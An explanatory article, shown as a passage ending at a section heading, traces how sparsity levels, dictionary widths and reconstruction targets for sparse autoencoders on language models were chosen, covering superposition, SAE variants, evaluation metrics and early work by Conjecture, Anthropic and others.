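# How sparsity, dictionary size and reconstruction targets became standard in dictionary learning for language models

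## What a sparse autoencoder does and which settings must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to rewrite it in terms people can interpret. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use for tests, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. The SAE describes each vector with a few active units from a much longer list, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. The method is a form of dictionary learning, an older technique for expressing data as combinations of a few standard parts.

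Anyone who trains an SAE must choose how many units can be active at once, how many units to have in total, and how closely the reconstructed vector must match the original.

### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

Single neurons are often a poor place to look for concepts because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

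One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features (concepts of its own) than it has dimensions, and that each feature has its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement of one feature picks up traces of others. The overlap causes little error as long as few features are active at once.

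*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, in which two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when $p$ is 1% but only a third when $p$ is 40%. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on features being rare and, in this case, on a nonlinear decoder.

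Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a single on/off neuron must help predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training can favor a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Because of this reasoning and failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons, they left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

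If superposition holds, the decomposition needs more directions than the vector has dimensions. Standard methods such as principal component analysis cannot supply them, since they return at most one direction per dimension. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions can, but infinitely many combinations of its entries rebuild the same vector. Dictionary learning therefore looks for a sparse combination, meaning one with few terms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

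Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Bricken and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, which approximates the solution, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot read from its activations.

### The equations and one training step

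Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries and let the SAE have $m$ hidden units, called latents. (Older papers call these units "features" as well, which blurs the line between what the SAE has learned and what the language model represents.) The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

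$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The columns $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the decoder matrix are the dictionary, one direction per latent, and $z_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the reconstruction. In its original form the SAE learns by minimising

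$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$.

In the recipe of Bricken and colleagues, each training step uses 8,192 activation vectors, shuffled so that they come from many different texts. The program encodes and decodes each vector, computes the loss, and calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. It then removes any part of the gradient that would only change the length of a dictionary direction, because every direction must keep length one. If the lengths could vary, the SAE could halve every latent's activation and double the length of its direction, which would cut the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.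 The Adam optimiser then adjusts the weights. The full run took a million steps.

Latents that stop firing during training and never recover are called dead latents. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead latents to model the error left by the live ones. These changes brought the share down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents. Because of dead latents, a dictionary's nominal size can far exceed the number of latents in use.

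### Four ways to set the number of active latents

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly, because a count changes in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else. The main SAE types differ mostly in how they work around this problem.

The L1 penalty replaces the number of active latents with the sum of their activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0, but how much lower is known only after training. The penalty also makes the activations of the remaining latents too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this effect shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and illustrate it with one latent whose correct activation is 1. Training minimises $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=1$ the activation is one half. A value of $\lambda$ that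 works in one project also may not suit another. If the activations double in size, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ gives a different L0.

TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty. For each token, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ by construction. Gao and colleagues adopted the method partly because it removes the need to tune a penalty coefficient. Its drawback is that a token carrying almost no information gets as many latents as a complicated one.

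*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the requirement that every token use exactly $k$ latents. The encoder takes a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the whole batch. Tokens still use $k$ latents on average, but some used only one and others more than 80. The special token that marks the start of a text was among those that used very few. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this selection with one fixed threshold for all latents, so that a token's result does not depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate the threshold from the smallest values that were kept. With a fixed threshold, the average number of latents used on new text can differ from $k$. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

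JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own and learn it:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the encoder's output before any cut-off. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the count directly with $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_0$, which adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. They deal with the missing slope by averaging over inputs. Raising a threshold slightly switches a latent off only on the few inputs where its value was just above the old threshold, so the average count and average error change smoothly. Their rates of change can be estimated from values in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises a threshold when the weakest activations above it reduce squared error by less than $\lambda$, and lowers it when they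 reduce it by more. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty.

The penalty coefficient still sets L0 only indirectly. To match $k$ values of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a variant that targets a chosen L0, with the penalty $\lambda\,(\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_0/L_0^{\text{target}}-1)^2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that someone has to choose a target L0 whichever method is used.

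### Measuring size, sparsity and reconstruction

The quantities below recur in nearly every SAE paper. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation vector. $H$ is the language model's average next-token prediction loss. It is written $H_{\text{orig}}$ when the model runs normally, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ when zeros replace it.

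| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | $\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_0$ | average number of latents active per token |
| Width | $m$ | number of latents in the dictionary |
| Expansion factor | $m/d$ | latents per dimension of the activation vector |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | $\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$ | average squared distance between activation and reconstruction; some authors also divide by $d$ |
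| Explained variance | $1-\dfrac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}$ | share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures |
| Loss recovered | $1-\dfrac{H_{\text{SAE}}-H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}$ | share of the damage from deleting the activation that the reconstruction avoids |

For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, an expansion factor of 32 gives $32 \times 768 = 24{,}576$ latents, the largest dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained on that model. At an L0 of 50, the share of latents active on a typical token is $50/24{,}576$, or about 0.2%, and the average latent fires on roughly one token in 490. The two weight matrices used to encode and reconstruct each 768-dimensional vector together hold about 38 million numbers.

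MSE depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so authors usually divide it by the error of always guessing the mean. Gao and colleagues call the result normalised MSE. Explained variance is one minus normalised MSE, so a normalised MSE of 0.2 means that 80% of the variance is explained. Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction error affects the language model's loss. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the activation set to zero and 3.2 with the reconstruction in its place, loss recovered is $1-0.2/5.0$, or 96%. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, but zeroing an activation raises the loss so much that even poor reconstructions can score well.

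Researchers usually compare types of SAE by training several of each at different L0 values and plotting reconstruction quality against L0. This sparsity–reconstruction curve is the field's standard chart, and researchers consider a type better if its curve shows less error at the same L0.

### Why the settings cannot be chosen separately

With width held fixed, allowing more active latents lowers the error. With L0 held fixed, widening the dictionary also lowers it. The two effects also interact. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and fitted the normalised MSE with

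$$L(m,k)=\exp(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_m\ln m+\gamma\ln k\ln m)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k)$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ describes how width and $k$ interact. Its fitted value is negative ($-0.042$), so extra width helps more when more latents may fire. With the fitted constants, doubling the width cuts the first part of the error by about 11% at $k=32$ and about 18% at $k=512$. The second part does not depend on width. It is about 0.20 at $k=32$ and 0.16 at $k=512$, and if the fit held at every dictionary size, the error would never fall below these values. The fit holds only while $k$ is small relative to the dimension of the activation vector.

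A researcher can therefore choose only two of the three settings freely. For a given model, layer and training method, L0 and width together determine the reconstruction error, so requiring 90% explained variance at a given width also fixes L0, whether or not the researcher reports it.

Because of this interaction, Gao and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare MSE across widths. A wider SAE can pass more information at the same L0, so a lower error may reflect only that extra information. For example, identifying which 50 of 24,576 latents are active takes about 515 bits, and doubling the number of latents adds about 50 bits.

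### Why no score identifies the right values

An SAE could score perfectly on the sparsity–reconstruction curve and still be useless. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could keep a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with only one active latent, but, as Gao and colleagues remark, it would have no structure worth studying. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, and call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

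Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their choices. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, reasoning that the best decomposition would be the most compact. This measure did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with an L0 in the hundreds could score better on it than sparser ones. They instead used a combination of signs, including their own reading of the latents, how often latents fired, and reconstruction error.

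Later tests evaluate the latents more directly. Sparse probing starts with a labeled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The tester picks the one or few latents whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then checks how well those latents alone classify new text. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. However, sparse probing covers only concepts that someone has labeled, and a latent can match its description without corresponding to anything the model being studied uses.

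Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so these tests cannot compare a dictionary with the true features. Researchers choose the width, which Shi and colleagues distinguish from the unknown number of features. L0 is likewise distinct from the number of features truly active on a token. In synthetic data, the experimenter decides which features exist and when they fire, so the true L0, the average number of active features, is known exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used such data to show that when an SAE's L0 is below the true value, a dictionary that mixes features together can reconstruct better than the correct one. Researchers usually prefer SAEs that reconstruct well at low L0, so they can choose the wrong dictionary.

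Researchers settled on standard values for sparsity, dictionary size and reconstruction, and many published findings rely on sparse autoencoders trained with them. Where did those values come from, and does any evidence or theory show that they recover a model's features better than other values would?

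## Where the first targets came from

The first researchers to train SAEs on language models inherited two requirements from earlier work: a dictionary should have more entries than the data has dimensions, and each data point should be represented by only a few of them. Three projects between December 2022 and October 2023 then worked out specific numbers for both.

### Sparse coding before language models

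Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding to explain the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. In 1996 they trained a dictionary to rebuild patches of natural photographs from a few active entries, and many of the learned entries resembled the edge detectors that physiologists had found in that area. Their 1997 paper covered overcomplete dictionaries, which have more entries than the data has dimensions. Others later applied dictionary learning to language. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2018) decomposed word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Yun and colleagues (2021) decomposed activations from all layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

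*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) lists the three language studies as precedents for SAEs. The arguments for sparsity that came with this tradition support a low L0 but don't specify a value. Bricken and colleagues cite an old hypothesis that many of the hidden causes behind natural data are rarely present, and add that the few features researchers had already found in language models seemed to be very sparse.

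Biology doesn't supply a target level of sparsity. One explanation for sparse activity in the brain is that firing uses energy. Bricken suggests that noise may be the main reason, and saving energy a side benefit. In his experiments, networks trained to remove random noise from images became sparse without any penalty on activity, and fewer neurons were active when there was more noise. If he is right, the best level of sparsity depends on how noisy the data is.

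### A test with known features

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether an SAE finds the right features in synthetic data. For their interim research report, *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, they placed 512 feature directions at random in a space of 256 dimensions, or two features per dimension. For each artificial activation vector they switched on five features on average (a true L0 of 5), gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added them up.

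Some features were more common than others. The team drew correlated probabilities, made them decay exponentially along the list of features, and rescaled them to keep an average of five features active. For each feature, a separate random draw then decided whether it was present. Once the probabilities are fixed, knowing that one feature is present gives no information about any other. In text, by contrast, the token "Canada" always occurs with the features "country" and "North America". Conjecture's data therefore gave the SAE little opportunity to mix correlated features, the mistake that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later observed when L0 was too low.

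The SAE minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{d}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\alpha}{m}\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $m$ the number of latents and $\alpha$ the L1 coefficient. To score the result, the team compared each true feature direction $\mathbf{f}_g$ with every dictionary direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, kept the closest match, and averaged over the $G$ true features:

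$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_j,\mathbf{f}_g)$$

The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a perfect dictionary has a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 1.

Coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 recovered the true features. At low coefficients, the SAE reconstructed the data well with the wrong directions, as the researchers had thought quite possible. Reconstruction error alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the dictionary was correct.

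Dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of features, or 512 to 4,096 latents, recovered almost all of the features, and the score fell only slowly as width increased. Conjecture took this as a sign that a dictionary only has to be large enough, within the limits of available compute. But the score does not penalize extra latents, because it uses only the best match for each true feature. A dictionary with 512 correct latents and 3,584 meaningless ones would still get a perfect score. Conjecture acknowledged part of this problem, that the score does not detect redundant copies of a feature.

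Larger dictionaries also needed larger L1 coefficients, at least partly because the loss divides the L1 penalty by $m$. Multiplying the whole loss by $d$ gives the usual form, squared error plus $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$, where $\lambda=\alpha d/m$. With 512 latents $\lambda$ is $\alpha/2$, but with 4,096 it is $\alpha/16$, one eighth as large for the same $\alpha$. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly". He explained that if the number of true features stays the same, a larger dictionary needs more total penalty, and that dividing by its size had made good settings harder to find.

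The team tried one alternative to the L1 penalty, which was to train autoencoders to remove noise. These autoencoders also recovered the true features, but the range of noise levels that worked was narrower than the range of L1 coefficients that worked. The researchers kept the L1 penalty because it was easier to tune.

### Three ways to choose settings without knowing the features

To choose settings for a language model, the Conjecture team looked for patterns in the synthetic results that would also be visible in real data.

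Dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than there were true features, and they became common when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Among the settings that produced no dead latents, the one with the largest dictionary and the largest penalty coefficient had exactly 512 latents and a coefficient of 0.177, which was inside the range that worked.

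Another method used the two parts of the loss, the reconstruction error and the penalty term. As the coefficient rose, the reconstruction error stayed nearly level and then jumped. The penalty term had a similar flat stretch before it dropped to zero, when no latents fired. Where the two flat stretches overlapped, the SAE had recovered the features. The team rescaled the logarithms of both terms and added them to get one map of good and bad settings. The map showed clearly where the coefficient was too high, but it was harder to use for judging dictionary size.

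The last method compared dictionaries with each other. Two dictionaries of the correct size should both learn the true features, so they should match closely. A dictionary that is too small learns blends of features, or only the most common ones, and matches a larger one poorly. Two dictionaries that are too large each have surplus latents that do not match. Agreement between a dictionary and all larger ones should therefore peak at the correct size and coefficient, and it did on the synthetic data.

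On a real model the patterns were missing or faint. The team trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and applied SAEs to its MLPs, each a block of 1,024 neurons inside a layer. No latents were dead, even in a dictionary of 102,400. The loss map showed no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, and the region of highest agreement might have extended beyond the largest size tested.

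The absence of dead latents suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features, and Conjecture published this estimate with heavy warnings. Sharkey later regretted giving a figure, because many people read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The amounts of data support this suspicion. Conjecture stored about 15 million activation vectors, or roughly 150 for each latent in the largest dictionary, while Bricken and colleagues later used 8 billion, or about 61,000 for each latent in theirs. Latents that are still changing when training stops will differ between dictionaries even if a correct set of features exists, so the low agreement is weak evidence about the model.

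A follow-up in early 2023 used a much smaller model, with only 64 MLP neurons per layer. The slides, *Minor sparse coding update* by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, again cover many combinations of L1 coefficient and dictionary size, but this time the plots looked much more like those from synthetic data. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, which announced the slides, gives a "very, very" tentative estimate of 512 to 1,024 features in one layer, or 8 to 16 per neuron. About 600 of them were easy to label. The slides leave out the combined loss map because, according to a reply under *A small update*, it had been the hardest plot to use for telling full recovery from partial recovery.

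Researchers kept comparing dictionaries after they stopped using the combined loss map. In their June 2023 replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, Logan Riggs and a co-author repeated the small-model experiment and again treated a close match with larger dictionaries as the main sign that a feature was correct. They found many more such matches than the activation space had dimensions. But a match shows only that two training runs produced the same result. If training for low error at low L0 causes both runs to blend two features in the same way, the blend will match too.

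By July, researchers had turned to a different kind of test. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* compared dictionaries by their automated interpretability scores. Such a test can rank dictionaries, but it neither requires nor provides an estimate of how many features exist.

### A smooth trade-off in small language models

Sharkey supervised the next project, which moved to existing language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They worked mostly on the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, which has 512 entries in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger.

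Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 coefficient and plotted the share of variance left unexplained against L0. Conjecture's synthetic data had produced a flat stretch followed by a jump, but here the curve was consistently smooth, for example in the MLP of the first layer, and no setting stood out. Cunningham and colleagues took the lack of a "bump" or "knee" as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, and added that confirming this would take many more experiments.

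If every token had 20 active features and the dictionary contained them all, reducing L0 from 25 to 20 would barely affect reconstruction, while going below 20 would remove real content. The curve of reconstruction quality against L0 should then bend at 20.

However, whether a bend is visible depends on how the features' strengths are distributed. Suppose that each token has $s$ active features in perpendicular directions and that the SAE keeps the $k$ strongest. If all have equal strength, the unexplained share of the squared length is $1-k/s$, which falls in a straight line and stops at zero when $k=s$. If their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Conjecture's data, and $s$ is large, the unexplained share is $(1-k/s)^3$. Keeping half of the features then leaves 12.5% unexplained, and keeping 80% leaves only 0.8%, so the curve flattens long before $k$ reaches $s$. A correct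 decomposition exists in both cases, but only the first curve has an obvious bend. The smooth curves in Pythia are therefore weak evidence against a correct L0, though they do mean that a researcher could not find one by looking for a bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since argued that a correct L0 exists for a given set of training data.

Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionary width made little difference to how interpretable the latents were. They scored interpretability automatically, using GPT-4 to describe the latents and GPT-3.5 to predict their activations. With the L1 coefficient fixed at 0.00086, even dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation vector has entries scored about as well as larger ones. The small dictionaries reconstructed less of the activation, which was a reason to prefer wide ones, but the interpretability scores gave no basis for choosing a particular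 width.

Their main comparison with older methods used two latents per dimension. This ratio seems to have been common in at least one group, since *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a team that "largely used a feature ratio of 2x".

A separate experiment tested whether sparsity helps to locate the parts of a model that produce a given behavior. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another by predicting the recipient's name. The researchers replaced the values of selected latents with those from the same sentence with a different recipient, then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the altered sentence. Latents from sparse dictionaries achieved a given change with fewer replacements than principal components did. A dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty had no such advantage. With larger penalties,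 poorer reconstruction limited how close the predictions could get. The experiment supports using some penalty, but it doesn't identify a best value.

Reconstruction was far from complete. When the SAE's output replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 25 to 40, equivalent to an increase of about 0.47 in the prediction loss. Cunningham and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their dictionaries and proposed training future ones on the change in the model's output instead of on squared error.

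The project also changed how researchers interpreted dead latents. When a dictionary for an MLP layer had twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to analyse. By Conjecture's reasoning, either the penalty was too strong or the dictionary was too large. If the dictionary was too large, the layer might have fewer features than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues instead treated the dead latents as a failure of training. More latents stayed active when they gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, which suggests they were at least partly right.

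### How Anthropic chose its settings

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their results in October 2023. They describe their SAE as similar to Conjecture's. One of Cunningham's co-authors wrote in a post, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, that both teams followed the Conjecture report, but was unsure how directly it had influenced Anthropic.

The Anthropic team chose a simple model, a one-layer transformer. They reasoned that it probably had fewer features than a deeper one, so a small dictionary that took little compute to train might cover all of them, and they could test many settings quickly. They published 90 dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 for each of the model's 512 neurons. Most of their detailed analysis concerns one dictionary with 4,096 latents, eight per neuron.

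Bricken and colleagues call this factor of eight "more modest" than the largest expansion, and it was not an estimate of how many features the model has. Their results suggest that 4,096 latents were too few to cover them all. As they widened the dictionary, they kept finding more latents, including rarer ones, partly because broad latents split into more specific ones. They concluded that they had not found all the features of even this small model.

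The team tried to settle such choices by total description length, but this failed partly because the measure could favor an L0 in the hundreds. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Halving the typical error in each of 512 entries saves about one bit per entry, or 512 bits per vector. Identifying one more active latent out of 4,096 takes at most 12 bits, and recording its strength might take another 8. An SAE can therefore use 25 more latents on every token and still give a shorter description if they halve the error. The calculation ignores whether a person can understand the latents. Later researchers returned to description length with different ways of calculating it.

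Bricken and colleagues had no single measure to go by, so they relied heavily on feature density, the share of tokens on which a latent fires. The densities of all latents add up to L0, so a histogram of densities shows whether L0 comes from a few common latents or many rare ones. They used these histograms to see how many latents the SAE had recovered and how rare the rarest of them was.

Histograms of how often each latent activated often had two peaks. In one run, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all latents in the more frequently active group seemed interpretable and almost none in the other group did, so the team regarded the rarely active group as an artifact of SAE training. The two groups often overlapped in wide dictionaries with a large L1 coefficient, and the team needed further statistics to separate them, including how closely each latent's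 encoder and decoder directions matched.

Density can be measured exactly, but the team trusted it because it agreed with their impression of which latents made sense. They describe that agreement as anecdotal. They then used density histograms to judge other choices, so those choices also depend partly on that impression. Judging dictionaries by the number of latents they recover also favors wide ones, because that number kept rising with width.

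The support for their settings varied from choice to choice:

| Choice | Support from Bricken and colleagues | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| More latents than neurons | The superposition hypothesis predicts more features than neurons; wider dictionaries kept yielding new latents | Argument and measurement |
| Eight latents per neuron for detailed study | A "modest" size compared with 256 per neuron | Judgment |
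| L1 coefficient | Plots of L0 against the transformer's loss with the reconstruction in place, for several coefficients and widths | Measurement, with the trade-off judged by eye |
| 8 billion training vectors | More data made latents look "sharper" and more interpretable | Judgment by eye |
| Lower learning rate with enough training steps | Lower total loss and more "real" latents in the density histograms | Measurement, partly calibrated by eye |
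| Restarting dead latents during training | Lower total loss and more latents in the interpretable group | Measurement, partly calibrated by eye |

The team said their methods for choosing settings were "far from perfect". They had introduced their changes to the standard autoencoder at different times, and the changes could affect one another, so they offered intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous tests of each one.

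Restarting dead latents also removed what remained of Conjecture's first method. At four points in the first 100,000 training steps, the program took latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps and pointed them at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Once training revives dead latents, their number is no longer a reliable sign that the dictionary is too large.

An L1 coefficient from one project was also hard to reuse in another because each project wrote its loss differently. Conjecture averaged both the squared error and the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues summed both. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic averaged the error over the entries of the vector but summed the penalty. If all three losses are rewritten with both terms summed, for a vector with 512 entries and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, a coefficient of 0.001 becomes a $\lambda$ of 0.000125 in Conjecture's loss, 0.001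 in Cunningham's and 0.512 in Anthropic's, so the strongest penalty is 4,096 times the weakest.

Latents can get high automated interpretability scores even when the model has learned nothing about language. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, and its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model. Many of them fired on only a single token, so they were easy to describe and predict. When a member of the team scored latents by hand with a 14-point rubric, the trained model's latents did better. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that width hardly affects interpretability rests on similar automated scores, so it may partly reflect how easy the latents were to describe.

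Good reconstruction at low L0 was not a reliable guide either. In a comment under *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, another of Cunningham's co-authors said Anthropic had also tried dictionaries based on FISTA, an iterative algorithm that searches for a sparse combination separately for each input. According to the comment, these dictionaries could reach lower reconstruction error than SAEs at the same sparsity, but they worked less well. The commenter suggested that the link between sparsity and interpretable latents might break down as encoders become more powerful, and said someone should test this rigorously.

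## How released models, software defaults and benchmarks fixed the targets

At the end of 2023, each project still formulated its loss differently, and nobody had a measure for identifying the right sparsity or width. By the end of 2024, researchers could copy a published recipe, download a trained SAE or accept a software library's defaults. Many of the available values were similar, at 50 or 100 active latents per token and 8, 16 or 32 latents per dimension. The people who published these values rarely claimed to have shown that they were the best.

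### Recipes that others could copy

In early 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Each has 24,576 latents, or 32 per residual stream dimension. According to his announcement, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, his earlier SAEs had about 50,000 latents and took 20 hours to train on a billion tokens. After he added "ghost gradients", a loss term meant to revive dead latents, very few latents seemed to die, so he halved the dictionary. Training then took three hours on 300 million tokens.

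After Bloom published, a reader found a bug in the ghost gradient code. Bloom concluded that the term had not worked as intended, and that the later layers had few dead latents because the dictionary was smaller. He still thought the SAEs were quite good. But he had chosen the expansion factor of 32 to save training time and because he misread an experiment, without estimating how many features GPT-2 small has.

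Bloom used one L1 coefficient, 0.00008, for every layer rather than aiming for a particular L0. L0 rose from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, while explained variance fell from 99% to about 92%. Part of the rise in L0 may come from the fixed coefficient, because activation vectors get longer in later layers, which weakens the L1 penalty relative to the squared error. Bloom wrote that it was unclear what L0 should be. He accepted higher values than he had previously considered ideal because they improved reconstruction and the latents he checked still seemed interpretable.

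Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April of that year, contains a recipe that deals with this problem of scale. The team multiplies all activations by a constant so that their average length is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The aim is for an L1 coefficient to mean the same thing in models of different sizes. The team suggests 5 as a reasonable default and gives results for small models, all with 131,072 latents:

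| Activations | L0 at coefficient 2 | L0 at 5 | L0 at 10 | Loss recovered at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 100 | 39 | 20 | 96.4% |
| MLP, four-layer model | 264 | 70 | 26 | 92.9% |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 82 | 33 | 9 | 90.4% |

Even with rescaled activations, a coefficient of 5 gave L0 values that differed by a factor of two. L0 also depended on training length. In some cases, training half as many latents for twice as long lowered L0 by 30%, although the squared error and the L1 term changed by less than 1%. An L0 copied from such a run therefore partly reflects its training schedule.

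Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested every decision in the recipe separately, and that it had worked only on lowering the loss, which was not the ultimate objective. In practice, it chose L1 coefficients by how useful the resulting latents were in later analysis.

The recipe spread to Bloom's next release, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*. He states that he trained the three SAEs with the methods from Anthropic's April notes, although he left out the rescaling of activations for two of them. The SAEs cover three layers of Gemma 2B, a first-generation Google model, and have 16,384 latents each, or eight per dimension. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, dates the set to May 2024 on its *Gemma-2B* page.

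The three SAEs have mean L0 values of 54, 53 and 52, so Bloom probably aimed for about 50, though he does not mention a target. He called the release "quick and dirty", meant it to unblock other researchers, and warned that the SAEs were probably under-trained. He thought up to 7,000 latents might be dead in one of them, which would leave about 9,400 live latents, or fewer than five per dimension. Another SAE with the same expansion factor of eight might therefore have a different number of working latents.

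### The 20-to-100 rule

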